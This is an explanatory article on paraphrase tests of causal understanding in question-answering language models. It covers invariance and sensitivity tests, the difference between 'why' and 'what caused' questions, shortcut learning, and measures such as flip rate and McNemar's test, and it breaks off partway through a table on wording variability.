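# Paraphrase tests of causal understanding in question-answering models

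## What a rewording test measures

A paraphrase test of causal understanding rewords a question about causes and checks whether a question-answering language model still gives the same answer. Researchers run such tests because a right answer alone does not show how the model arrived at it. The model may have worked out what caused what, or it may have responded to a word that usually appears with that answer.

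Anyone who can answer "What caused the fire?" can also answer "What was the cause of the fire?" A model might be given this short report: "A faulty heater caused the fire. A newspaper first gave the cause of the fire as a cigarette." It might then find the sentence that shares the longest run of words with the question and return the cause named there. For the first question, the longest shared run is "caused the fire", so the model correctly answers that it was the heater. For the second, the longest run is "the cause of the fire", so the model wrongly answers that it was the cigarette. A test that used only the first wording could not show whether the model understood the report or was matching words.

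A causal question asks what brought something about, what it led to, or what would follow if someone changed something. In a paraphrase perturbation, a tester rewords a question without changing its meaning or correct answer, then asks the model again. A surface pattern is a feature of the wording, such as a keyword or the word order, that lets a model predict the answer without reasoning about causes.

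Collecting a data set can introduce surface patterns. *Causal Question Answering with Reinforcement Learning* (2023) takes yes/no causal questions from a larger collection, using templates that contain a "cue word", a word that is a good sign of a causal relation, though some cue words refer to a cause more often than others. A model trained only on questions from such templates gets no causal questions without a cue word in training. Similar patterns appear outside causal data. In *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets*, Gardner, Basmova and colleagues (2020) report that questions about the order of events in DROP, a reading test, typically follow the order of the paragraph. A model could do well on those questions by assuming that events happened in the order the text mentions them.

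### Invariance and sensitivity

A paraphrase test is an invariance test, which changes the wording but keeps the meaning, so the answer should stay the same. Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond Accuracy*, adapted the idea from software engineering, where testers can check a program through its inputs and outputs without looking at the code. A sensitivity test makes a small edit that does change the meaning, so the answer should change. For example, "What caused the fire?" becomes "What did the fire cause?" Gardner and colleagues built sets of such edits for ten data sets. In one example, an astronaut's career "followed a normal progression once she was picked", and the edit replaces "once" with "before", which reverses the order of events. Models of that time scored up to 25% lower on the edited items than on the originals.

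An invariance test is not enough on its own, because a model that ignores the question never changes its answer and so passes. Ribeiro and colleagues found that models with high ordinary scores can fail both to keep an answer when the meaning stays the same and to change it when the meaning changes. They tested two small language models, BERT-base (2018) and RoBERTa-base (2019), after fine-tuning, which means further training on examples of one task. The task was to judge whether two questions are duplicates, and both models got about 91% right on the standard data. When the researchers put "Do you think" in front of a question such as "Can I gain weight from not eating enough?", BERT failed to recognise the duplicate in 69% of cases and RoBERTa in 25%. RoBERTa also rejected 98.6% of pairs like "Does Anna love Benjamin?" and "Is Benjamin loved by Anna?", which mean the same, and accepted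 as duplicates every pair like "Does Danielle support Alyssa?" and "Is Danielle supported by Alyssa?", whose meanings differ.

Consistency is how often a model gives the same answer to different wordings of one question, whether or not that answer is correct. In *Measuring and Improving Consistency in Pretrained Language Models*, Elazar, Kassner and colleagues (2021) measured it with 328 paraphrases covering 38 factual relations and found it poor in every model they tested. Their statements were about facts in general, so the result doesn't show how consistent models are about causes in particular.

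### Pearl's three kinds of question

Causal questions also differ in what it takes to answer them. In *Theoretical Impediments to Machine Learning With Seven Sparks from the Causal Revolution* (2018), the computer scientist Judea Pearl sorts them into a three-level hierarchy.

| Kind | Example | Notation |
|---|---|---|
| Observational | The alarm is ringing. How likely is a fire? | $P(Y \mid X=x)$ |
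| Interventional | If we switch the heater off, how likely is a fire? | $P(Y \mid do(X=x))$ |
| Counterfactual | The heater was on and the house burned. Would it have burned with the heater off? | $P(Y_{X=x} \mid X=x', Y=y')$ |

The symbol $do(X=x)$ means that someone sets $X$ to $x$ rather than observing that value. The kinds of question form a hierarchy because answering a question at one level requires information from that level or a higher one. Observational data do not settle an interventional question without added assumptions about causes.

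*Causal Parrots* (Zečević, Willig and colleagues, 2023) illustrates the gap between correlation and causation with the well-known correlation between countries' chocolate consumption per head and their Nobel laureates per head ($r = 0.791$). A country's chocolate consumption helps to predict its number of laureates, but importing more chocolate would presumably not produce more laureates, because wealth is the likely cause of both. A causal graph, a diagram in which arrows run from causes to their direct effects, would have one arrow from wealth to chocolate, another from wealth to laureates, and none between chocolate and laureates.

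"Does smoking cause cancer?" is an interventional question. "What caused the fire?" is about a single past event and belongs with the counterfactual questions. The survey *Causal Machine Learning* (2022) also classifies "Was it the aspirin that stopped my headache?" as counterfactual. Observational questions are not strictly causal, because answering them requires no causal information, but they make a useful comparison. If a model also handles reworded observational questions badly, it has a problem with wording in general.

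### From a changed answer to a conclusion

In *Caliper*, Yu and Zhou (2026) write the premise of an invariance test as an equation for variable renaming, a related test that changes the names of the variables in a causal problem but keeps the relations between them. Let $q$ be a question, $T(q)$ the same question reworded, $R$ a reasoner that uses only the meaning, and $M$ the model being tested.

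1. $R(q) = R(T(q))$ for every $q$, because the two wordings have the same meaning.
2. $M(q) \neq M(T(q))$ for some $q$.
3. So $M$ is not a reasoner like $R$. Something besides the meaning affects its answers.

This argument is valid but proves little. Its conclusion does not identify the "something" or rule out that meaning plays a part. A model that reasons about causes nearly all the time but fails on one odd phrase satisfies the premises just as well as the crude rule about the fire. This is why it matters how often answers change, and on which questions. The argument also assumes that the model would repeat its answer to the *same* wording, which is why Zečević and colleagues switched off the randomness in their models' output.

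Most experiments report the change as an accuracy drop, which is accuracy (the share of right answers) on the original questions minus accuracy on the reworded ones. This difference can hide changes in individual answers. If rewording turns ten right answers wrong and ten wrong answers right, the accuracy drop is zero even though twenty answers changed. *Same Question, Different Answers* (2026) makes this point about benchmarks in general and argues for scoring a model over several wordings of each question. The flip rate, the share of questions on which the answer changes in either direction, would count all twenty changes.

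Accuracy has another weakness when one answer is much more common than the other. If 10 of 100 causal claims are true, a model that always answers "no" scores 90%. Researchers then often report F1, the harmonic mean of precision $P$ (the share of the model's "yes" answers that are right) and recall $R$ (the share of the true claims that the model found):

$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

The model that always answers "no" finds none of the true claims, so its F1 is zero.

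### What a changed answer leaves open

A model that answers a reworded question incorrectly may simply have misread the new wording. Zečević and colleagues give an example, about weight rather than causes, in which a change of wording turned a wrong answer into a right one. Asked whether a kilogram of metal or a kilogram of feathers is heavier, GPT-3 (2020) chose the metal. The researchers then gave it the claim that metal is heavier, followed by "is what most people say, but in reality", and GPT-3 continued that they weigh the same. The added words hint at a trick, so the new prompt is not a true paraphrase, but they contain no information about weights. GPT-3 could already produce the fact, but the plain question did not elicit it. *Causal Understanding by LLMs* (2025) acknowledges the same uncertainty about its own results, since its experiments cannot distinguish models that never learned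 causal patterns from models that learned them and failed to apply them.

A drop in accuracy after rewording sometimes comes from the scoring. *Flaw or Artifact?* (2025) tested seven language models, including members of the GPT and Gemini families, on six benchmarks with twelve prompt templates. Much of the apparent sensitivity to wording came from rigid scoring, which marked correct answers wrong when the model phrased them in an unexpected way. The variation shrank substantially when another language model judged the answers by their meaning. The benchmarks were not causal, and scoring did not explain all of the sensitivity, so the finding is a reason to check the scoring before believing a drop, but not to dismiss every drop.

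Accuracy can also drop on reworded questions because the model saw the original questions word for word during training, which gave it an unfair advantage that rewording removes. *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs* (2025) tentatively suggests that this happens on benchmarks. In that case, the wording affects the answer because the model memorized a particular question, not because it follows a general keyword rule.

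A paraphrase may also change the question. Zečević and colleagues asked models about pairs of variables in five wordings, including "Are X and Y causally related?", "Does X cause Y?" and "Does X influence Y?" GPT-3's causal graphs changed markedly from one wording to another, but this is not necessarily a failed invariance test because, as the researchers state, the five wordings are not equivalent. The correct answer to "Are cancer and smoking causally related?" is yes, while the correct answer to "Does cancer cause smoking?" is no, so a model with perfect knowledge would change its answer too. In 22 of the 23 combinations of model and data set that the researchers scored, the models predicted a larger share of one-way arrows when the question had a direction, as a careful reader would. Rewording a question with "why" is riskier still, because the new question can be about a purpose as well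 as a cause. The researchers' small experiment with synonyms is closer to a fair test. In it, GPT-3 predicted more arrows after "age" was changed to "aging".

An answer that stays the same when a question is reworded is even weaker evidence than one that changes. Two other models in that study, Luminous and OPT (both 2022), answered only "Yes" or only "No" after seeing certain worked examples. A model that always answered "Yes" would get 75% of the study's questions about chains of causes right, and rewording them would never change its answers.

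Answers drawn from memory can be both correct and stable across rewordings. Zečević and colleagues took 16,567 cause-and-effect pairs from ConceptNet, a database of everyday facts, and wrote each pair in five wordings and in both directions. An OpenAI model turned every sentence into a list of numbers that reflects its content. To answer a new question, the procedure did no reasoning; it looked up the nearest stored sentence and predicted a causal link if that sentence had cause and effect the right way round. ConceptNet contains "smoking causes cancer" almost word for word, and the procedure got that link right in all five wordings. For a link between driving style and fuel, where the database held only a looser match, it got four of the five right. The "cause" wording matched a reversed sentence, in which a lack of fuel causes driving.

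Gardner and colleagues write that tests of this type have only "negative predictive power". Failing one shows that something is wrong, but a pass doesn't rule out problems, because no tester can try every nearby wording.

### Two readings of good causal scores

These tests bear on a disagreement over why language models do well on causal questions. Emre Kıcıman, Robert Ness, Amit Sharma and Chenhao Tan (2023) see a useful new capability. Zečević and colleagues (2023) argue that the models recite causal facts from their training text. In their account, the fact that altitude lowers temperature shows up in both thermometer readings and encyclopedia sentences, but a language model learns only from the sentences, by picking up correlations between causal questions and the statements that answer them. They conjecture that a model answers a causal question correctly only when the fact was in its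 training text and reproducing it was the best way to fit that text. They admit that two of the three things needed to prove this are nearly impossible to check.

Much of the argument has turned on the Tübingen pairs, a set of 108 pairs of quantities such as altitude and temperature, where the task is to say which causes the other. Language models score well on it. Zečević and colleagues object that the models see only the names of the quantities, never the measurements, and that some of the official answers are educated guesses. The objection about guesses seems to me the wrong way to discount a high score, since doubtful labels should

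 lower a model's score unless the model had memorised them. The point about names is stronger, because it leaves text as the only possible source of the answers.

The two camps partly agree. According to AIhub's *#AAAI2024 workshops round-up 2* (2024), Kıcıman stressed at a workshop on the question that language models can help in applied causal work even if they lack fully general causal abilities. Zečević and colleagues report that Kıcıman's team accepts recitation as a reasonable explanation of its own results. Zhang, Bauer and colleagues (2023) took a similar middle position in *Understanding Causality with Large Language Models*, writing that models could answer from existing causal knowledge but could not yet satisfactorily discover new knowledge.

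Sharma, from Kıcıman's team, later helped Srivastava, Nagalapatti and colleagues (2025) collect evidence of memorisation for *Realizing LLMs' Causal Potential Requires Science-Grounded, Novel Benchmarks*. They tested models such as GPT-4 (2023) on causal graphs from the standard collections. Given a graph's name and variables but none of its arrows, the model filled in the arrows of three small, old graphs perfectly (F1 of 1.00). On four graphs from recent papers, its F1 was 0.00. A method that builds graphs from a language model's answers scored 0.93 on one of the old graphs and 0.54 on a new one of similar size, about Alzheimer's disease. Part of that gap may reflect difficulty, since the five experts behind the Alzheimer's graph disagreed a good deal. A score of 0.54 is also well above zero for a graph the model had not seen, though medical texts may well mention many of its individual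 links. Srivastava and colleagues think that even pure memory of scientific facts would save scientists time.

The two readings predict different results for only some reworded questions. A model with a usable grasp of causes should mostly give the same answer to a true paraphrase, whether the fact is famous or obscure, with occasional slips on awkward phrasing. A model that recites should give a stable answer where the training text states the fact often and in many ways, but its answer should be more likely to change where the fact is rare or the new wording is far from the familiar one. *On the Reliability of Large Language Models for Causal Discovery*, by Feng, Qu and colleagues, offers some support for the recitation reading. It found that OLMo and BLOOM, open models whose training text researchers can search, were good at recognising causal relations that occur frequently in that text.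 However, mere exposure seems not to be enough, since *Causal Understanding by LLMs* found no benefit from it.

Under both readings, therefore, the answer to "Does smoking cause cancer?" should be stable, so paraphrasing that question cannot show which reading is right. Questions about causes that the model cannot have read about provide better evidence. Zečević and colleagues tried six such questions about causal chains, using invented words such as "Quab", "Blaong" and "Wahrg" for the causes and effects. Without worked examples, GPT-3 (2020) got none of the six right and GPT-4 (2023) got all of them. Six questions is a very small sample, but reciting stored facts does not easily explain GPT-4's result.

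## Whether "why" and "what caused" ask the same thing

"Why did it happen?" and "What caused it?" can be used as paraphrases in a test for many events, but they can have different answers when somebody acted on purpose. Suppose a model reads, "The council closed the bridge for repairs after a barge struck a pier." "For repairs" answers "Why was the bridge closed?" but not "What caused the closure?", because the repairs came after the closure. The answer to the second question is that a barge struck a pier.

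A tester might write "the barge" in the answer key for "What caused the closure?", then reword the question with "why" and keep the same key. The tester would then mark "for repairs" wrong, although it correctly answers the new question. This could produce a large accuracy drop. For example, a test might have 100 short passages, 40 that resemble the bridge sentence and 60 that describe events without a purpose, such as floods. A perfect reader answers all 100 "what caused" questions correctly but, when asked "why", gives the purpose for 30 of the 40 bridge-like passages. The score falls to 70%, an accuracy drop of 30 points and a flip rate of 30%, even though the reader made no mistakes.

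### What "why" can ask for

"Why was the bridge closed?" has at least four kinds of answer.

| "Why" asks for | Possible answer | Does it also answer "What caused the closure?" |
|---|---|---|
| A cause | A barge struck a pier. | Yes |
| A person's reason | The council feared that the pier would collapse. | Arguably, since the fear led to the decision |
| A purpose | Engineers were going to repair the pier. | No |
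| A justification | Nobody should have to drive over a damaged bridge. | No |

A justification defends the closure, whether or not it motivated the council. "Why" is the wider question because the barge answers both wordings, while the purpose and the justification answer only "why". Some "why" questions are about facts that have no cause. A good answer to "Why is 91 not a prime number?" is that 91 is 7 × 13, but no event made 91 composite.

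Cause and purpose can overlap. Somebody might say that the *need* for repairs caused the closure, which turns the purpose into an earlier condition. English has more specific questions than "why", since "how come" leans towards the cause and "what for" asks for the purpose. *Island-sensitivity of two different interpretations of why in Chinese* (2022) describes a reason reading of *weishenme* ("why"), typically answered with "because", and a purpose reading, typically answered with "in order to". The answer in Chinese therefore usually shows which reading the speaker chose. The English "because" is a less reliable sign, since it can also introduce a purpose, as in "because they wanted to repair it".

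Grammar can also remove one of the readings. Chapman and Kučerová (2016), in *Structural and semantic ambiguity of why-questions*, argue that a "why" question has no purpose reading when its verb phrase has the simplest structure, but can have one when the verb phrase is more complex. If they are right, a rewording that keeps "why" but restructures the rest of the sentence could change which answers are correct.

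People do differ over these readings in practice. In *Why Did the Chicken Cross the Road?*, Stengel-Eskin, Guallar-Blasco and colleagues (2022) studied questions about photographs, each answered by up to ten people. They found that often some people answered a question with a cause and others answered it with a purpose. The researchers deliberately picked questions likely to be ambiguous, so their counts don't show how common this disagreement is in ordinary questions.

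### The contrast behind the question

Two people can agree that "why" asks for a cause and still want different answers. The philosopher Bas van Fraassen explained this by treating a why-question as a combination of three things:

$$Q = \langle P_k, X, R \rangle$$

$P_k$ is the topic, the fact to be explained. $X$ is the contrast class, a set of alternatives that includes $P_k$. $R$ is the relevance relation, which determines what kind of thing counts as an answer, such as a cause or a purpose. A full answer has the form "$P_k$, in contrast to the rest of $X$, because $A$".

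In the bridge example, $P_k$ is that the council closed the bridge. The barge is a good answer if the alternative is that the council left the bridge open, but a bad one if the alternative is that it kept one lane open. A damaged pier would be a reason either to close the bridge or to keep only one lane open. In the second case, a better answer might be that the engineers needed the whole width of the road.

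In these terms, "what caused" fixes $R$ but leaves $X$ open, so it is narrower than "why" but still depends on context. When asked what caused the closure, one person may name the barge and another the damaged pier. If there had been fog on the river, a third might name the fog. An answer key that accepts only "the barge" is too strict even for the "what caused" version.

Besch and Gerstenberg (2026), in *Why Someone Asked "Why"*, illustrate the contrast problem with the bank robber Willie Sutton. When asked why he robbed banks, Sutton answered that banks were where the money was. The questioner wanted to know why he robbed banks at all, but Sutton explained why he robbed banks rather than other places.

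Their experiment used 200 participants and 15 short stories to test how people work out the unstated alternative in a "why" question. One group chose the alternative they thought the asker had in mind in questions such as "Why did Sally open the window?" Separate groups judged what could happen next, which alternative was closest to what happened, or what could have happened instead. Judgments of what could have happened instead matched the first group's choices best, with a correlation of 0.82, compared with 0.62 for closeness and 0.58 for what could happen next. So people seem to pick the alternative by looking back from the outcome and considering what else could have happened.

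Besch and Gerstenberg then gave the same stories to four language models, asking each model about each story 50 times. Each model's most frequent choice of contrast was compared with the most frequent human choice, and the two matched in 12 of 15 stories for Llama-3.1-70B (2024), 10 for GPT-5.2 (2025), 6 for Mistral-7B (2023) and 5 for Qwen2.5-7B (2024). With three options per story, random guessing would match in about 5 stories.

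They also compared the full spread of choices using cross-entropy, which is lower when two spreads are more alike. One half of the human participants scored 0.86 against the other half, while Llama scored 1.65 and GPT-5.2 scored 1.75. Choosing evenly among the three options would have scored about 1.10, better than either model. Cross-entropy rises sharply when a model keeps picking one option where people disagree, so part of the gap probably reflects how rarely the models varied their choice. The matches on the most frequent choice are easier to interpret, and they suggest that the two larger models often, but not reliably, found the contrast that most people had in mind.

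A model that gets the contrast in a "why" question wrong may still be able to identify the causes, just as Sutton's answer was true even though it addressed the wrong contrast. Besch and Gerstenberg conclude that people may need to state the contrast when they ask chatbots "why" questions. The same advice would suit testers, who could ask, "Why did the council close the bridge instead of keeping one lane open?"

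### How causal data sets read "why"

Several data sets avoid the ambiguity by defining "why" as a request for a cause. For *WikiWhy* (2022), researchers searched Wikipedia for passages containing causal keywords. Paid workers then extracted a cause and an effect from each passage and wrote a "why" question whose answer was the cause. The paper gives "Why was the river diverted?" as an example of a question that nobody can answer without more context. The question also invites a purpose as its answer, since people usually divert rivers to achieve something.

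*CommonWhy* (2026) likewise defines its "why" questions as asking for the cause of an effect, but it accepts several causes as separate, equally valid answers. A model can therefore be marked correct for naming a different cause from the one the question-writer thought of, but not for giving a purpose.

The best-known large collection keeps the readings apart. Bondarenko, Wolska and colleagues (2022), in *CausalQA*, built Webis-CausalQA-22, a set of 1.1 million causal questions with answers, and sorted questions about what lies behind an event into causes, goals, purposes and enabling circumstances. Three of their examples show how unevenly "why" converts into "what caused":

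- "Why does a mosquito bite itch?" asks for a cause, and "What causes a mosquito bite to itch?" is a true paraphrase.
- "Why did Jean Valjean take care of Cosette?" asks for a goal. "What caused Jean Valjean to take care of Cosette?" moves attention from what he wanted to what had happened to him.
- "Why do gaming chairs have a race car design?" asks for a purpose, and a version with "what causes" is barely natural English.

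### Other supposed equivalents

Other common substitutions have similar limits. Each of those below is safe in some sentences and changes the question in others.

| Substitution | When it holds | When it fails |
|---|---|---|
| "cause" → "affect" | The question is only whether X makes a difference to Y | Vaccination affects the number of measles cases but does not cause measles |
| "cause" → "lead to" | The steps between X and Y don't matter | An argument led to a resignation, but the person could have chosen to stay |
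| "cause" → "result in" | Y is an outcome, and X and Y keep their roles | The tester writes "result from", which swaps cause and effect |
| "X caused Y" → "Y because X" | "Because" introduces a cause | "There was a fire, because the wall is black" gives evidence for the fire |
| "killed" → "caused to die" | Somebody directly killed somebody | A clerk's mistake delayed an ambulance, which caused a patient to die, but few people would say that the clerk killed the patient |

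"Affect" is the weakest of these words. Anything that causes a change in Y affects Y, but something can also affect Y without causing it, for example by preventing it or making it slightly more likely. Replacing "causes" with "affects" can still be fair in an abstract problem that defines what its arrows mean, and researchers made this replacement in problems of that kind for the Corr2Cause data set.

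"Lead to" and "because" can also describe conditions that only made an event possible. The master's thesis *Toward Fine-grained Causality Reasoning and Question Answering* (Wang, 2022) separates causing from enabling and preventing. Following earlier psychological work, Wang defines A as enabling B when B requires something like A but also has another cause. The thesis's own introduction blurs this distinction with "because" when an investigator finds that a house fire broke out because of the lack of a smoke alarm. A missing alarm may explain why nobody put the fire out in time, but it would be an odd answer to "What caused the fire?"

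The main risk with "result in" is reversing the question. The templates in *Causal Question Answering with Reinforcement Learning* have to change the order of cause and effect depending on the question word and the causal word. "Did the rain result in the flood?" and "Did the flood result from the rain?" are equivalent only because the nouns have also swapped places. If a program replaces only the verb, it produces a different question, and the model's answer should change.

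Some connecting words do not reliably signal a cause. Stasaski, Rathod and colleagues (2021), in *Automatically Generating Cause-and-Effect Questions from Passages*, found that "as", "so" and "since" were worse guides to a causal link than "because". They kept matches on those three words only where a grammar program labelled the word as a conjunction, and made some other small repairs. The share of extracted links that paid workers judged causal rose from 70% to 83% in school science textbooks and from 68% to 79% in Wikipedia passages. These percentages are rough, because the workers agreed with one another only slightly more than chance. Still, a tester who swaps "because" for "since" may change a statement about cause into one about time. Experiments that change the connective or the voice of a sentence about two events need the same care.

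### What surface patterns the wordings may trigger

Even when two wordings are equivalent, they may lead a word-matching model to different parts of a text. Given "what caused", a model could look for "caused" or "caused by" and return the neighbouring phrase, which is often the answer. "Why" gives it no such word to match, but it could learn to look for "because", "due to" or "in order to". *A Survey on Why-Type Question Answering Systems* (2019) describes some early systems that were designed to work this way. They searched for hand-written causal patterns, such as a verb followed by "because", and kept the passages that matched.

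*Why Machine Reading Comprehension Models Learn Shortcuts?* (Lai, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) studied how trained models come to rely on shortcuts such as question-word matching. A "who" question calls for a person and a "when" question for a time, so if a passage contains only one date, a model can answer a "when" question by returning it, without using the rest of the passage.

To study this, they built 7,072 pairs of items from SQuAD, a set of questions about Wikipedia passages. They reworded each question by machine-translating it from English to German, then to Chinese and back to English. One reworded question was "Who was named the most influential music girl?", and its passage stated that *Forbes* had rated Beyoncé the most powerful female musician. The harder version of the passage also mentioned a singer called Lisa, so a model had to recognise the paraphrase to choose between the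 two names. The shortcut version left out the sentence about Lisa, so Beyoncé was the only person a model could choose.

A second data set, with 8,514 pairs, tested simple word matching, the rule behind the heater and cigarette examples. The researchers reworded the sentence that held the answer. The harder version contained only the reworded sentence, while the shortcut version also kept the original, which shared most of its words with the question.

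They trained two models, BiDAF (2016) and BERT-base (2018), on sets of questions in which 0% to 90% were shortcut items. F1 here measures word overlap between the model's answer and the correct one. On the harder question-word items, BiDAF's F1 was 69% after training with no shortcut items and 55% after training with 90%. BERT-base also did worse on harder items as the share of shortcuts rose. Scores on the shortcut items stayed fairly steady, so an ordinary test full of such items would not have shown the decline.

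Two probes tested whether the shortcuts were also easier to learn. In the first, which used the question-word data, BERT-base took 250 training steps to reach an F1 of 90% on the shortcut items and 350 steps on the harder ones. The second switched off some of the 768 units in the model's last layer. BERT-base needed 96 units to reach 91% on the shortcut items and 384 on the harder ones. When the two kinds of item were mixed, the models learned the shortcut first. Lai and colleagues suggest that once the shortcut answers most of the training questions, the few remaining errors do little to move the model toward a better method.

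The idea that "why" prompts a model to look for "because" extrapolates from this result, since the question-word data set contains only "who", "when" and "where" questions. "Why" is also a less specific clue than "when", because causes and purposes don't have a recognisable form as dates do.

In a closer example from the word-matching data, the question is "Why do these defections occur?" The shortcut passage includes "Most of these defections occur because of economic or financial factors", while the harder passage has only "Most of these errors are caused by economic or financial factors". BERT-base, trained with 10% shortcut items, answered correctly from the shortcut passage after 380 steps and from the harder one after 630. Lai and colleagues present this as slow learning of the link between "why" and "caused by". But the translation also changed "defections" to "errors", a different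 thing, so the delay may have had little to do with the causal wording. They checked 80 training questions by hand and found four that the rewording had made unanswerable.

The evidence about causal keywords in Wang's thesis is weaker. The thesis introduced FineCR, a data set drawn from financial analysts' reports, and tested whether models could tell if a sentence expressed a causal relation. RoBERTa-large (2019) reached an F1 of 84.6% over 51,025 sentences divided into training and test sets, compared with 94.3% for people. The thesis concludes that keywords such as "since" and "because" easily sway the models, in both correct and incorrect predictions. In one error, a model labelled a sentence containing "since the beginning of 2017" as causal, although "since" only gives a date there. In another, the sentence contained "what we view as".

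That conclusion rests on eight example sentences, and some of them fit other explanations just as well. In the sentence with "view as", a bank also "generates" a return, and "generates" often marks a causal link. Wang attributes one of the model's correct labels to the word "since", but there too it only gives a date, and the sentence also contains "strong enough to result in". A controlled test would change one word at a time, for example replacing "view as" with "consider", and check whether the label changed.

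Both studies describe older models trained on one narrow task, and a search found no repeat of either with newer models. Their results don't carry over directly to current chatbots, which usually answer such questions without training on a single data set. The mix of shortcut and harder questions in a chatbot's training data is unknown, and nobody can vary it from 0% to 90% as Lai and colleagues did. More recently, Besch and Gerstenberg studied how models interpret "why", but they did not test keyword matching.

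### Comparing the two wordings directly

A search also found no experiment that asked the same model "why" and "what caused" about the same events. Webis-CausalQA-22 contains questions collected using seven word patterns, including "why" (about 505,000 questions), "cause" or "causes" (about 313,000), and separate patterns for "affect" or "effect" and for "lead to". However, the questions differ in subject as well as wording, and Bondarenko and colleagues report scores by source rather than by wording. After fine-tuning, the F1 of UnifiedQA (version 2, 2022) ranged from 0.10 on questions from a Reddit forum to 0.94 on machine-generated questions, and differences this large could easily hide any effect of wording.

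Splitting the scores by pattern would not solve this, because people use the wordings to ask about different subjects. In a search-engine log that Bondarenko and colleagues examined, a frequent "why" question was about failing to log in to a website, while most of the sampled questions that explicitly mentioned causes or effects were about health. FineCR has a related problem because its templates tie the wording to the relation. A link labelled "prevent" produces a question beginning "What will prevent", so comparing wordings would also mean comparing relations.

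A sound experiment would need matched items that follow the same passage with either "Why did the council close the bridge?" or "What caused the council to close the bridge?" These questions differ less than "Why was the bridge closed?" and "What caused the closure?", which also swap a verb for a noun. Invented passages would keep the model from answering from memory. Half could describe events with no purpose, such as a flood after heavy rain, where both wordings should get the same answer. The other half would describe purposeful actions, such as closing the bridge, where a change of answer may be correct. The first half would be an invariance test and the second closer to a sensitivity test.

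The answer keys should come from people, with each person seeing only one wording of an item so that the other wording doesn't influence their answer. Stengel-Eskin and colleagues offer a way to sort the answers. Their annotators grouped answers that addressed the same underlying question, even if those answers disagreed, and then edited the question until it fitted only one group. Sorting the answers this way would show how many people answer the "why" version with the barge and how many with the repairs. The key for each wording could then accept every answer that a reasonable share of people gave. The answers would also show whether people accept "the need for repairs" as a cause.

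With two keys, a tester can separate the model's mistakes from the key's. Let $A(w, k)$ be the model's accuracy on wording $w$ under key $k$. The accuracy drop that a careless test reports, using the "what caused" key for both wordings, splits into two parts:

$$A(\text{caused}, k_c) - A(\text{why}, k_c) = \underbrace{A(\text{caused}, k_c) - A(\text{why}, k_w)}_{\text{change in the model's performance}} + \underbrace{A(\text{why}, k_w) - A(\text{why}, k_c)}_{\text{effect of the wrong key}}$$

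For the perfect reader of the 100 passages, the first part is zero and the second is the whole 30 points.

Some passages should contain a false lead like the newspaper's cigarette, such as "Early reports wrongly said that an earthquake had caused the closure." The tester should also ask each question several times in identical words, and count only the changes in answers beyond those that repetition alone produces. If a model then gives the same answers about the flood under both wordings, but switches between the barge and the repairs about as often as people do, its changed answers are evidence that it understood the difference between the questions.

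## Separating the effect of wording from other errors

Even with a correct answer key, an accuracy drop can hide most of what rewording did to a model's answers. Suppose a model answers 80 of 100 questions correctly, and a tester then rewords them all. Ten right answers turn wrong and eight wrong answers turn right:

| | Right after rewording | Wrong after rewording | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right before | 70 | 10 | 80 |
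| Wrong before | 8 | 12 | 20 |
| Total | 78 | 22 | 100 |

The accuracy drop is only 2 points, but at least 18 answers changed. The flip rate may be higher than 18%, because the model may have given a different wrong answer on some of the 12 questions it got wrong both times.

A paired test, such as McNemar's test, checks whether the new wordings are harder than the old ones. It uses only the 18 questions answered correctly in just one wording, 10 in the old and 8 in the new, because the other 82 don't show which wording is harder. If neither is harder, each of the 18 is equally likely to go either way. Eighteen tosses of a fair coin split at least as unevenly as 10 to 8 about 81% of the time, so this drop is no evidence that the new wordings are harder. A split of 14 to 4 would mean a drop of 10 points, and a split at least that uneven would occur by chance only about 3% of the time.

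Wording could still have affected the answers despite the 10-to-8 result, since changes in opposite directions cancel out. But some of the 18 answers might have changed even if the tester had repeated the questions word for word. *EQUITRIAGE* (2026), an audit of gender bias in emergency triage, includes a control for this, in which Gemini-3-Flash (2025) received the same 500 patient descriptions twice with identical settings and its temperature, which controls randomness, at zero. If asking the 100 questions twice in the same words changed 6 answers, wording would account for only about 12 of the 18 changes.

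### Many wordings of one problem

A model might score 80% because it can't solve a fifth of the problems, or because it can solve all of them but gets a fifth wrong because of how they are worded. Testing only one wording per problem doesn't show which is true. Srikanth, Carpuat and Rudinger (2024) therefore collected several wordings of each of 1,000 problems for *How often are errors in natural language reasoning due to paraphrastic variability?*

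The study used two kinds of problem, each with two possible answers. In an abductive problem, the model reads how a story begins and ends and picks the more plausible middle. For example, if George decides to buy a TV and it turns out just as he'd hoped, a cracked screen is the less plausible middle. In a defeasible problem, the model judges whether a new fact makes a conclusion more or less likely. For example, learning that a woman's bowling ball went into the gutter weakens the conclusion that she is getting a strike. Both tasks often require knowledge of cause and effect, though the questions aren't explicitly about causes.

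A quarter of the problems were abductive. The rest came in equal numbers from three defeasible data sets, which covered scenes in photographs, everyday events and social norms. For each problem, three paid workers each wrote three rewordings of the part the model has to judge and left the background unchanged. As they typed, a display showed how much their wording overlapped with the original, which encouraged them to change more of it.

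The workers had to keep the correct answer and the situation the same, but they could add small details. "The man saved 10% with a coupon" was an acceptable rewording of "The man got a discount". One problem asked whether being too lazy to get out of bed makes it more or less acceptable to cancel a job interview. The researchers accepted a version about lacking motivation but rejected one about feeling sick, because sickness is a much better excuse.

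One of the researchers checked every rewording, and a second researcher and two outsiders also checked a sample of 100. The four agreed closely (Fleiss's kappa of 0.81, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement). After these checks, 7,782 rewordings remained, or about eight per problem. The kappa measures agreement about whether a rewording was acceptable, so it doesn't show that people would give the same answer to every version.

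### Deriving the measure

Let $\theta$ be the share of one problem's wordings that a model answers correctly. If a tester picks two wordings of that problem at random, the model gets both right with probability $\theta^2$ and both wrong with probability $(1-\theta)^2$. Adding these and averaging over all problems gives $P_C$, the probability that two wordings of the same problem agree in correctness:

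$$P_C = E[\theta^2 + (1-\theta)^2] = 1 - 2E[\theta(1-\theta)]$$

The same quantity, $E[\theta(1-\theta)]$, also measures how much of the variation in correctness comes from wording. Score each answer 1 if right and 0 if wrong, and let $A$ be the overall accuracy. The variance of all the scores is $A(1-A)$, and it has two parts:

$$A(1-A) = \underbrace{E[\theta(1-\theta)]}_{\text{between wordings of a problem}} + \underbrace{\mathrm{Var}(\theta)}_{\text{between problems}}$$

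The share due to wording is therefore

$$\frac{E[\theta(1-\theta)]}{A(1-A)}$$

Three models with an accuracy of 80% can have very different results:

| How the model reaches 80% | $P_C$ | Share due to wording |
|---|---|---|
| It gets 80% of the wordings right on every problem | 0.68 | 100% |
| It always gets half the problems right, and gets 60% of the wordings right on the other half | 0.76 | 75% |
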